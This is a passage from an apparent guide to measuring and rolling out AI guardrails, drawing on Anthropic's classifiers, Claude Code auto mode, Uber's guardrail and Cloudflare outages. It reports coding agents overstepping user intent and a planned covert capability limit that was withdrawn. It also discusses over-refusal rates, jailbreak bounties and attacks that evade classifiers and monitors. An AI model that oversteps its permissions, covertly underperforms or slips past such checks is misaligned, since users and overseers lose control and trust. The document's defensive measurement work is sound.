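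The older figure is the difference between two refusal rates, equal to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes this rise as not statistically significant. The newer figure counts single queries, and a conversation can contain many of them. Neither is strictly a false-block rate, because some of the refused requests may have been real attempts to get forbidden information. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* nevertheless describes the newer figure, 0.05%, as the refusal rate "on harmless queries" and calculates an 87% drop from the older one.

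Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design offers a closer comparison. It refused 0.073% of production queries, and the final design's rate was about a third lower. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but cost more to run. The traffic may still differ between the systems, and the paper gives two accounts of when it was measured. The main text describes a month in observe-only mode, while a caption refers to the first week after deployment.

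The false-positive rate also depends on the classifier's rules and threshold. When Sharma and colleagues gave a similar classifier the broader rules for all four kinds of weapon, its false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. An earlier prototype, which they had tuned almost entirely to stop attacks, refused 44% of traffic. The 0.38% refusal rate reported for "Constitutional Classifiers" could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred for a particular version.

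Anthropic instead measured misses by paying people to attack the system. Cunningham and colleagues count "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Attackers found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the researchers' version of the older design. These rates are per query by paid attackers, so they don't measure the share of real violations that get through. The counts are also so small that, if both systems were equally weak, the newer one would still do this well about 15% of the time.

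### Error rates for Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both false blocks and missed violations, measured on separate samples. The classifier has two stages. A fast yes-or-no filter leans towards blocking, and only the actions it flags go to a slower check that reasons about them. The intervals below are Wilson intervals calculated from the post's rates and sample sizes, since the post gives none.

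| What Anthropic tested | Sample | Error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked | 0.29% to 0.54% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed | 4.4% to 7.3% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", though the interval shows that it is also the least certain. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample, like incident reports, leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it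 overwrite the project's history.

A reviewer could find misses much faster by starting with the actions that the fast filter flagged but the slower check cleared. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions, so the slower check must have cleared about 60% of those that got through. On ordinary traffic, the actions it cleared made up only about 8% of the total. With so few cases, the 60% is only a rough guide.

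Even with a false-block rate of 0.4%, most blocks can be wrong. If 1 in 1,000 actions were dangerous, only about 17% of the blocks would be correct. Anthropic can tolerate this because a block doesn't end the session. The agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The chance of a false block also grows with the length of the task. At 0.4% per action, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block, so Gusto's figure could have come from sessions that contained no dangerous actions.

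*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test of auto mode, found far more errors. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the test used 128 scenarios based on four tasks, from which the agent produced 253 actions. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that went too far (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (20%). Over half the actions were violations, which would be extraordinary in normal use. Some actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check. Among the 160 actions of the type that the classifier does review, auto mode still missed 70% of the violations. The test is good evidence that auto mode handles these four tasks badly, but weak evidence of how often it fails in normal use.

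Anthropic also compared auto mode with people. A research firm hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (14%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Users approve 97% of all requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic needed planted commands to measure how often people approve dangerous ones. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful as a result.

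Anthropic's comparison of real sessions has a less reliable denominator because it covers only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode across all sessions. People may also choose the two modes for different work.

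### Averages and chains of guardrails

An average error rate can hide a guardrail's poor performance on one group. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) tested guardrails on Chinese-language prompts that included 238 legitimate questions about law and compliance, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign websites is a crime under a particular article of law. A baseline model not trained on such questions wrongly flagged 85 of the 238, or 36%, and another flagged 215. Chen attributes these errors to the models responding to alarming words rather than to how the questions were framed.

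In a general assistant, the overall false-block rate could hide these errors. If legal questions are 1% of traffic, and the guardrail wrongly flags 36% of them and 0.1% of everything else, the overall rate is only 0.46%, even though a lawyer would find the product unusable. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for ordinary conversations.

After training on similar questions, Chen's guardrail wrongly flagged only 1 of the 238, with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 2.3%. The labels are fairly reliable, since two specialists judged each prompt separately and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. But the training and test questions came from the same collection, and accuracy on a broader safety test fell from 60% to 57% until Chen mixed general examples back into the training. A team that improves results on one group of prompts therefore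 needs to measure the others again.

For the refund guardrail, useful groups might be orders paid for in two ways, orders in foreign currencies and very large orders. Each group needs its own sample. If the test included only 30 legitimate foreign-currency refunds and the guardrail blocked none of them, the upper bound on the false-block rate for that group is still about 10%.

False blocks accumulate when each request must pass several guardrails. If five guardrails each wrongly block 10% of legitimate requests, and their errors are independent, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of legitimate requests get through and 41% are blocked. To keep the total at 1%, each guardrail could wrongly block only about 0.2%. Errors are rarely fully independent, though. The total would be 10% if all five guardrails wrongly blocked the same requests, and 50% if no two of them wrongly blocked the same one. The separate rates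 give only this range, so the team has to measure the false-block rate of the whole chain.

A chain can also reduce false blocks if a single flag isn't enough to stop a request. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the lightweight first stage flags about 5.5% of traffic, but a flag only sends the conversation to a stronger classifier. The final decision combines both scores, and the system flags 0.05% of traffic. However, a chain misses more violations when the later stage clears something that the earlier one had rightly flagged, as happened in auto mode.

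### When nobody may read the traffic

Some companies can't label their traffic because contracts or privacy rules prevent staff from reading what customers write. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) proposes a partial substitute, a separate model that takes the input and the guardrail's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is right. This model learns from public datasets, which people are allowed to read.

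The three researchers, all at Microsoft, tested this with three guardrails and 13 datasets of attacks and ordinary requests. To imitate unfamiliar traffic, they held back one dataset at a time and trained on the others. The weakest guardrail's verdicts were right 58% of the time, so trusting every verdict would have scored 58%. The best method, GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples, correctly judged 84% of those verdicts as right or wrong. For the other two guardrails, the best gains over trusting every verdict were 11 and 14 points. Results varied sharply between datasets. On one guardrail, the method with the highest average helped on only six of the 13.

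In a stricter version, no model reads the text either, and only a scrambled numerical representation of each input is used. The gains nearly disappeared in this version, with results ranging from a loss of half a point to an improvement of three points.

A system can also use the predictions to decide which verdicts not to rely on. At the best settings, Faulkner and colleagues could keep 37.5% to 52% of verdicts if they accepted errors in 15% of those kept. This may be useful for choosing which requests to send to a stronger guardrail, but it is far from accurate enough for an audit. When guardrail errors are rare, most verdicts flagged as wrong may also be correct. Suppose a guardrail is wrong on 1% of real traffic, and the checking model flags 70% of those errors but also 10% of correct verdicts. Only about 7% of the flagged verdicts would be wrong. The model's probabilities also became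 less reliable on unfamiliar data, so a team can't safely average them to estimate the guardrail's error rate.

Another approach is to watch for changes in the classifier's scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compares a sliding window of recent scores, such as the last 100, with an equal number from a period when the classifier was known to work normally. The monitor measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) and raises an alarm when it exceeds a set limit.

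In 86.8% of 800 simulated runs, which covered four classifiers and five kinds of change, the monitor detected the change and raised no alarm on a matching unchanged stream. With a window of 100, detection took about 40 requests on average. Leong points out that the changed traffic was mostly harmful prompts and the normal traffic was benign, which made the change easier to detect. The test shows that the monitor can detect a shift in the mix of scores, but not that it can detect a drop in the classifier's accuracy. Attackers who find a wording that scores as harmless may barely change the distribution of scores.

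False alarms depend heavily on how the team sets the limit. On mixed production traffic, they were 5.4 times as common unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic. An alternative test raised false alarms on 0% to 1% of 200 unchanged streams per classifier, compared with 2% to 9.5% for the sliding window. By the rule of three, the true rate behind the 0% result could be as high as 1.5%. For 0 false alarms in 150 streams, the Wilson interval that Leong uses for rates would reach 2.5%. At that rate, a team running one such stream every hour would get about four false alarms a week.

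Disagreement between two classifiers is another signal that needs no labels. Leong took 49 harmful prompts that an automated attack had altered until one classifier scored them as safe. A second classifier, which the attack hadn't targeted, flagged 37 of them and missed the other 12. A team that is allowed to read some of its traffic could review such disagreements first, but it would still need a random sample to find what both classifiers miss.

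### What to measure

For the refund guardrail, the measures could look like this. The team should report each with its sample size and interval, and leave precision blank for any period without blocks because it is undefined.

| Measure | Denominator | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate | All refund requests that the guardrail checked | None needed |
| Precision | All blocks, without planted tests | Support staff review every block or a random sample |
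| False-block rate | All legitimate requests | The same review of blocks, divided by an estimate of legitimate traffic |
| False-block rate for a group, such as foreign-currency refunds | Legitimate requests in that group | A separate sample from the group |
| False-block rate of the whole chain | Legitimate requests that enter the first guardrail | Review of blocks by any guardrail in the chain |
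| Customers wrongly refused at least once | Customers with legitimate requests only | The review of blocks, grouped by customer |
| Miss rate among approvals | All allowed requests | Stratified review, weighted by group size, with a second reviewer for each find |
| Recall on real violations | Correct blocks plus estimated misses | The reviews of blocks and approvals together |
| Recall on planted violations | Planted violations of each kind | The person who planted them |
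| Reported misses | None, since the count is only a minimum | Audits, bank disputes and staff reports |
| False alarms from a shift monitor | Periods in which nothing relevant changed | A fresh review of traffic after each alarm, and at random times without one |

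## Turning on blocking in stages

In the earlier example, the refund guardrail ran without blocking anything, and in a month it would have blocked 40 refunds, ten of them legitimate. The team can fix the causes of those ten false blocks, but live blocking may reveal other causes. It is safer to start blocking where a false block is unlikely or does little harm, and to extend blocking from there.

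Customers with only one payment on record are a good first group, because they have no duplicate charge to reverse and so never need that exception. The team can also reduce the harm from false blocks by sending blocked refunds to a support worker instead of refusing them. A customer with a legitimate claim then waits an hour but still gets the money.

| Blocking applies to | Stop if | Way back |
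|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | A forbidden refund goes out, or the agent tells the customer it has paid a refund that the guardrail blocked | Return the rule to logging |
| Customers with one payment on record | Support staff find any false block | Return the rule to logging and pay the refunds it wrongly stopped |
| Also a tenth of other customers | One cause produces two false blocks | A person approves every refund while engineers restore the previous version |
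| All customers | The guardrail blocks three customers within an hour | The same |

The team should assign customers, rather than individual calls, to the blocking group. If the team turned on blocking for a random tenth of calls, a customer whose refund the guardrail stopped could ask again and succeed nine times out of ten.

Turning on blocking for a tenth of customers would produce only about four blocks a month. The team needs 29 blocks to have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects one block in ten. Collecting that many would take seven months at this stage, or about three weeks with blocking on for everyone. A small stage is therefore useful mainly for finding faults that affect every block, such as a crash in the refund tool. The log from the observing stage is better for finding rare false blocks.

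The alarm in the last row would seldom go off by chance. If 40 blocks a month arrive independently during an eight-hour day, three fall within the same hour about twice a year. The alarm has to count customers rather than blocks, because an agent that retries a refused call can produce three blocks by itself. A burst of blocks may also be an attack. If the alarm returned the rule to logging, someone could switch off the guardrail by sending a few forbidden requests and then collect the refunds. At this stage, a person takes over instead.

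Engineers should rehearse each rollback method on a copy of the live data. Suppose the new version of the guardrail stores refund totals in cents and the previous one reads them as dollars. After a rollback, a customer who has received $150 would appear to have received $15,000, and the guardrail would block that customer's next refund. A rollback also doesn't reverse refusals the new version has already made, so the team needs a list of the affected customers.

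### What happens after a block

Once the guardrail starts blocking refunds, the agent may repeat the same call, split the amount into smaller refunds, or offer a voucher that the rule doesn't cover. The customer may also phone the support desk, where someone pays the refund by hand through a different tool. The guardrail's log shows a successful block in each case. To find these workarounds, the team can search the payment service's records for any money or credit that reached the same customer in the week after a block.

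Successful appeals give only a minimum count of false blocks, because some wrongly blocked customers give up. The team also needs to find conversations that end soon after a block and read some of them.

While the guardrail blocks for a random half of customers and only logs for the rest, the team can measure the effect of blocking by comparing customers in each half whose refunds received a "block" verdict. If there are 40 such customers a month, each half will have about 60 after three months. The team would then have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 50% in the share who contact support again, but would probably miss a smaller rise. The comparison should start from each customer's first "block" verdict, because later verdicts depend on whether the first refund went out.

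Attackers also try again after a refusal. Pal and colleagues tested Uber's guardrail against language models that had several turns to get past it. Attackers who knew that a guardrail existed gained nothing from also knowing which model it used. The exact list of requests that the agent accepts helped them most, but the guardrail still blocked over 85% of attacks by the most capable attacking model. The attacking models refused to write 17% to 71% of the opening attacks, so a determined person might do better. A detailed explanation of a block can help an honest customer correct a request, but it can also reveal part of the list of accepted requests to an attacker.

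### How Uber releases a new policy

Uber's Persona Guardrail is a classifier. A language model receives a description of what one agent is for, reads a customer's request or the agent's final answer, and returns a single word, allow or block. Each agent has four lists, of allowed and blocked requests and of allowed and blocked answers. To draft the first list of allowed requests, Uber has a language model read the agent's code, tools and instructions. Pal and colleagues then describe these steps for every change:

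1. **Frozen copy.** The system copies the four lists into a snapshot. Later edits to the original lists don't affect it, and engineers who want to change lists already in use have to edit a clone.
2. **Three test pools.** The snapshot has to meet preset thresholds on clear cases that should never fail, on attacks and difficult boundary cases, and on examples from live traffic. Engineers keep the examples that prompted a change out of the tests that judge it.
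3. **Human review.** An independent reviewer has to approve every activation.
4. **Observe-only operation.** The snapshot runs on a sample of live traffic, and the team examines cases where its verdicts differ from those of the policy in force.
5. **Limited enforcement.** The snapshot blocks for part of the traffic before it becomes the active policy. If results worsen, the team stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous snapshot.

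The same snapshot goes through all five steps, but it doesn't include the classifier. Several agents can share one classifier, so a new classifier model could change their verdicts without changing any snapshot.

Every agent at Uber also uses a central blocklist of attack patterns, so an entry added once applies everywhere. Pal and colleagues present this as an advantage, but a badly worded entry could block legitimate requests to all agents at once, and they don't say whether new entries go through the same stages. They also don't give the share of traffic in the limited rollout, how long it lasts, or how much worse the results must get before the team stops it. Another company could copy the order of the steps but would have to work out these numbers itself.

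### What refining the allowlist achieved

Pal and colleagues built a benchmark called PAGE, with messages to and from four imaginary agents that handle office work, Slack, banking and travel. They generated some messages with a language model, wrote others from templates, and took the rest from existing benchmarks. Each message is one turn by a user or an agent. The main comparison uses 1,004 legitimate messages and 996 that the guardrail should block.

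| What the classifier received | Wrongly approved, of 996 | Wrongly blocked, of 1,004 |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 249 (25.0%) | 37 (3.7%) |
| An allowlist | 99 (9.9%) | 37 (3.7%) |
| The allowlist after one revision | 47 (4.7%) | 36 (3.6%) |
| An allowlist and a blocklist | 20 (2.0%) | 82 (8.2%) |
| A blocklist only | 488 (49.0%) | 87 (8.7%) |

For the revision, they read the errors from the previous run and reworded the list. Most of the improvement came from catching more harmless requests outside an agent's job, such as asking the banking agent to book a hotel. The guardrail caught 57.3% of these at first, then 83.3%, and then 93.5%. It already caught 92.6% of attacks with only a general description, and caught 97.0% with the revised list.

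The first drop, from 25.0% to 9.9%, is partly due to how the benchmark works. The labels follow the allowlist, so the classifier that received only a general description was scored on some boundaries the description didn't include. A refund agent's policy might exclude questions about delivery, but no classifier could infer that from the words "customer-service agent".

Pal and colleagues revised the list using errors on the same benchmark, so the second drop might have come from fitting the list to the test messages. To check, they split the messages in half. The first list wrongly approved 11.0% on one half, and a revision based on those errors wrongly approved 4.8% on the other. False blocks fell from 4.2% to 3.2%. The improvement therefore wasn't just memorisation of individual messages, although the two halves probably share templates, and about one in six messages in the main collection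 is a repeat.

The false-block rate also depends on whether the guardrail should allow messages that combine a legitimate request with a forbidden or unrelated one. A further 180 messages were of this kind, and the guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. If those blocks count as mistakes, its false-block rate was 17.1% instead of 3.6%. The refund agent's team would face the same choice when a customer asks for a refund and a poem in one message. The team could also have the agent handle the refund and ignore the poem, but a guardrail that returns only allow or block can't separate the two requests.

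Compared with the revised allowlist, adding the blocklist prevented 27 wrong approvals on PAGE but caused 46 more false blocks. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the messages can do and on the base rate. The results also differed by agent. With the revised allowlist, the guardrail wrongly blocked 6.4% of legitimate messages for banking and 0.8% for travel, which is a good reason to turn on blocking one agent at a time.

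### The error rates Uber reports from production

Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% and wrongly allows less than 2% "across various agents". To label live examples, Uber gives a stronger language model the agent's policy and the conversation, but not the guardrail's verdict, and the model judges whether the policy permits the exchange. Reviewers then independently decide the cases where the guardrail and the stronger model disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree. This is better than treating the stronger model's judgment as the truth, and checking some agreements can reveal errors that both models make.

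The paper gives no sample size, period or confidence interval for the two production rates, and no figures for individual agents. It also doesn't make clear what the rates are percentages of. If the 2% is a share of violations, as in the benchmark, the guardrail catches more than 98% of them. If it is a share of all traffic, and 1% of traffic breaks the policy, a stub that allowed everything would also score below 2%.

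An earlier test on one of Uber's own agents makes the false-block figure plausible. The classifier approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests in three sets, including one of the most frequent requests and one random sample. But it approved 5% of unrelated requests and 15% of attacks. Those last two rates are hard to reconcile with a miss rate below 2%, unless Uber improved the policy afterwards or real violations are easier to catch than the test attacks.

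### Speed under load

The 15% was partly a result of choosing a faster model. Uber wanted 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds, because a customer waits for one check on the request and another on the answer. A slower model approved only 7% of the same attacks and 96% to 99% of legitimate requests, but its median time was 150 milliseconds, compared with 95 for the model Uber chose. An even faster model took 81 milliseconds but refused between a third and half of legitimate requests.

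Pal and colleagues later ran the chosen model on a single accelerator chip at 5 to 50 calls a second. The median response time stayed between 19 and 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within about 61. Load had a greater effect on the slowest calls. At 5 calls a second, 99% of calls finished within 76.77 milliseconds, but this time was over 100 at 30 calls a second and reached 104.15 at 50. These times exclude the application and the network, so a customer would wait longer.

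The slowest 1% of checks matter if the application has a time limit. With a limit of 100 milliseconds and 50 calls a second, more than 1 call in 100 would end without a verdict, or at least 43,000 a day. The average time could still look excellent, especially if the dashboard counted only finished checks. When the refund team tests its guardrail at the busiest traffic it expects, it should count the checks that never finish and find out what the refund tool did with each one.

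In a sample of 23,738 prompts, Uber's system rejected 2.1% before its model ran because they were longer than the limit of 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Pal and colleagues don't explain what the customer then sees. If the application refuses these requests and most are legitimate, they alone would push the false-block rate above 1%, so the reported rate would have to exclude them. If the application lets them through, an attacker can avoid the check by making a prompt longer than the limit.

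### A ten-minute outage

When a guardrail breaks, times out or rejects an input, the refund tool gets no verdict. It then either pays the refund anyway (fails open) or doesn't pay it (fails closed).

Suppose the refund agent receives 20,000 requests a month, spread over eight hours a day, and the guardrail goes down for ten minutes. About 14 customers ask for refunds in that time. The earlier review found 30 violations a month with an average overpayment of $100, so ten minutes of failing open would cost about $2 on average. Failing closed would delay 14 customers, nearly all of them with legitimate claims.

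The refund tool should fail closed, even though failing open looks better on these figures, because the average assumes that nobody takes advantage of the outage. Someone with 50 accounts who noticed it could request $1,000 on each and leave with $50,000, which the company may never recover. That person might also have caused the outage by flooding the guardrail with requests. A late refund is easy to put right, particularly if the tool holds the 14 requests and resubmits them when the guardrail returns. The tool should do this and tell customers that their refunds are pending.

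If the outage lasted a whole working day, there would be about 670 requests, perhaps too many for the support team to check by hand. The company could then let the tool pay refunds of up to $50, once per customer and up to $1,000 in total. The tool would need its own counter to enforce these limits, since the guardrail's counter would be unavailable. The company would lose at most $1,000, and some customers with small claims would still get refunds.

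Both choices leave work to do after the outage. If refunds went out, the guardrail's running totals are too low. A customer who received $150 during the outage could get another $150 until someone corrects the totals from the payment service's records. If the tool held the refunds, it has to release them gradually to avoid overloading the guardrail again. Each refund must also keep its original reference number so that the payment service can recognise a retry and avoid paying the refund twice.

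The decision is different for other actions by the same agent. If it adds a note to a customer's record, someone can delete a bad note later, so the agent can carry on during a guardrail outage and log what it did. If a customer reports a stolen card, blocking it late may lose money that can't be recovered, while unblocking it takes a minute, so the tool that blocks cards should fail open. For an urgent order of medicine, a wrong order or a late one could do permanent harm, so neither default is acceptable, and the company should either have a person on call or not give the agent that task.

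A single setting for the whole system can't handle these cases differently. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), a podcast for software testers, recommends that an application always stop safely when an outside guardrail times out. Stopping suits refunds but would leave the stolen card working.

### Cloudflare's second route to its servers

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was partway through a staged release when another change, which skipped the stages, caused an outage. In the staged release, Cloudflare was raising the limit on how much of each web request its firewall reads into memory, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. The higher limit was meant to protect more customers' websites from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites.

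During this release, engineers noticed that their internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the new limit, so they turned the tool off. They sent that change through a separate, faster system, and it triggered the crash described earlier.

The instruction went out at 08:47 and had reached every server by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, but the engineers didn't reverse the change until 09:11. The reversal took about a minute. If the instruction had gone to a few servers first, the same alerts could have kept it from reaching the rest.

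The engineers had followed a written procedure for the emergency switch, which had worked in several earlier incidents. The mistake had been in the code for years, but it affected only rules that run other rules, so a rehearsal on an ordinary rule wouldn't have exposed it. Teams have to test their rollback method on every kind of rule they may need to disable.

Cloudflare already knew that the fast system was dangerous. On 18 November, another unstaged change had disrupted its network for about two hours and ten minutes. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), traces that outage to a change in a database's permissions. The company had begun work on releasing settings in stages, as it did with software, but hadn't finished by 5 December. Cloudflare (2025) then gave the work priority over everything else under the name "Code Orange: Fail Small".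 It has since reported that it completed the changes that would have avoided both outages.

As in 2019, the change that caused the outage wasn't urgent, and Cloudflare could have rolled it out gradually. A refund team could send every change, including the removal of a rule, through the stages and reserve the fast route for a guardrail that is already hurting customers.

The crash also made the firewall fail closed, so visitors to the affected websites saw error pages. After the outage, Cloudflare planned to make such components fall back to a known good configuration or pass traffic unchecked. Passing traffic unchecked on 5 December would have kept the websites running but exposed those with the React flaw to attack. A website's owner is better placed than Cloudflare to know whether an outage or an attack would do more damage, and Cloudflare expects to let customers choose whether some services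 fail open or closed.

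## Releasing a system while its guardrail is unfinished

While the guardrail goes through its stages, the company also has to decide whether the refund agent should serve customers. It can hold the agent back until the guardrail is ready, release it unguarded, or release it with a narrow or broad guardrail. A narrow guardrail blocks only what looks clearly forbidden, while a broad one also blocks many borderline requests. Engineers can have a broad guardrail ready sooner because they don't have to draw the boundary precisely, but it turns away many honest customers.

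### Comparing the four options

Suppose users ask a system for 1,000,000 actions, of which 1,000 are violations. Each legitimate action is worth $1 if it goes through and nothing if the guardrail blocks it. The narrow guardrail has 90% recall and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions, while the broad one has 99% recall and wrongly blocks 20%. The value of each option is

legitimate actions allowed × $1 − missed violations × cost of one miss.

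| Option | Legitimate actions allowed | Missed violations | Value if a miss costs $500 | Value if a miss costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the system | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Release it unguarded | 999,000 | 1,000 | $499,000 | −$49,001,000 |
| Narrow guardrail | 989,010 | 100 | $939,010 | −$4,010,990 |
| Broad guardrail | 799,200 | 10 | $794,200 | $299,200 |

If a miss costs $500, the narrow guardrail is the better choice. The broad one prevents 90 more misses, which saves $45,000, but it also blocks another $189,810 worth of legitimate actions. If a miss costs $50,000, only the broad guardrail makes releasing the system better than holding it.

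Releasing the system unguarded is best only if a miss costs less than about $11. The narrow guardrail is best from there to about $2,100, and the broad one from $2,100 to about $79,900. Above that, the company should hold the system. In the earlier refund example, the average overpayment was $100, so the narrow guardrail would be best.

If each miss costs $50,000, releasing with the broad guardrail is better than holding only while the guardrail's recall exceeds about 98.4%, because 16 misses instead of ten would turn the gain into a loss. By the rule of three, the team would need roughly 190 test violations with no misses to show that recall is above this threshold. But a guardrail whose true recall is 99% has only about a 15% chance of catching all 190. After one miss, the team would need about 300 cases in total. To have an 80% chance of showing that a guardrail with 99% recall is good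 enough, it should plan for more than 2,000 cases.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats a blocked request as worthless, but some systems send blocked requests to a less capable model as a fallback. Suppose the fallback gives a legitimate user 80% of the value and can't help anyone commit a violation. At $500 per miss, the broad guardrail is then worth $954,040 and the narrow one $947,002. A good fallback therefore makes a broad guardrail much easier to justify.

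The average cost of a miss can also hide a rare disaster. An average of $50,000 could mean that every miss does that much damage, or that one miss in a thousand does $50 million of damage and the rest do none. In the second case, the company would usually end up $799,200 ahead with the broad guardrail, but about one time in a hundred it would lose around $49 million. A small company might not survive that. The loss might also fall on people who never agreed to the risk, but the calculation subtracts their losses from the company's gains as if the same person had both.

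The number of violations won't stay at 1,000 either. An unguarded system may attract people who want to misuse it, and determined attackers will search for requests that a guardrail misses. False blocks may fall mostly on one group of users. Holding back the system can also do harm if people use a worse product in the meantime. The company can combine options, for example by releasing the refund agent to a few customers and having a person approve large refunds.

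### Claude Fable 5's launch

Anthropic took the broad option with Claude Fable 5, released for general use on 9 June 2026. On the same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's launch announcement describes classifiers that check requests to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and look for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Developers who call Fable 5 from their own software get a refusal unless they set up the fallback, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

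The launch announcement said that Fable 5 would fall back for "most requests" in biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later said the company had intentionally launched with "almost all biology queries blocked".

Anthropic said it released Fable 5 with safeguards that were too broad because it wanted to make the model available safely as soon as it could. Its system card says the company put the classifiers' robustness and coverage ahead of their precision "in order to launch Fable more quickly". The August post adds that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

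Anthropic's earlier models had a narrower guardrail that blocked a small selection of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test described in the system card, biologists worked with experts in language models on a plan to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three teams with one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

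The broad option also depended on a suitable fallback model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the fallback, Opus 4.8, lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. It would therefore give someone planning an attack less help than Fable 5 could, while still giving a biology student a useful answer.

### How often requests fell back

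Anthropic reported that, in its own early data, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, cited higher figures from outside organisations that test models.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions in which the safeguards triggered | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in an index made up of ten tests | About 8% |
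| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Questions on biology and cybersecurity | Nearly 100% |

The figures differ partly because most sessions don't involve biology or hacking, while some benchmarks contain many science questions. None of them measures how often a guardrail wrongly blocks ordinary users.

The effect also varied widely by subject. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of sending them to Opus 4.8, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The same change cut its score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%.

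### What Anthropic published about misses

Anthropic published more about missed violations in cybersecurity than in biology. Its classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs on a benchmark of software attacks, a miss rate of 0.7%. But the runs weren't independent, because they repeated only 41 tasks. The first flag came after 27 turns on average. The runs also didn't include attempts to evade the classifiers.

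Anthropic reported that outsiders trying to evade its safeguards in a bug bounty had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Hours of failed attacks are useful evidence, but they don't show what share of real misuse the safeguards would catch.

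A classifier also doesn't stop an attacker from getting the model without its guardrail. The system card acknowledges that a highly capable state attacker who made a determined attempt might have a significant chance of doing so, for instance by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Anthropic judged the overall risk from novel chemical and biological weapons to be low but higher than for any of its previous models, with significant uncertainty.

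### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5's system card disclosed that one safeguard, unlike the rest, would make the model deliberately give weaker answers without telling the user. It would apply when the model detected requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported criticism from open-model researchers, policy experts and former Anthropic employees, including some who usually support AI safety work. Anthropic reversed the decision, and a spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". By 11 June the system card described a visible fallback to an Opus model instead.

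A hidden safeguard doesn't show attackers which requests to reword, but it also leaves users unable to tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. People who work nowhere near the forbidden subject may start to distrust every poor answer they get. The company also loses complaints that would help it find false blocks, because users can't report a block they don't know about. The spokesperson warned that users might see more false blocks while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

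### Suspension and return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Outside researchers had reported a way past the cyber safeguard. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that a US official confirmed the order.

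Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that one narrow bypass shouldn't force a company to recall a commercial model, and that applying such a standard generally would halt nearly all new releases. According to the statement, every safeguard in the industry has gaps, so Anthropic relies on several layers of protection and on monitoring to catch whatever gets through. Anthropic had also begun keeping customers' data on these models for 30 days to help detect attacks.

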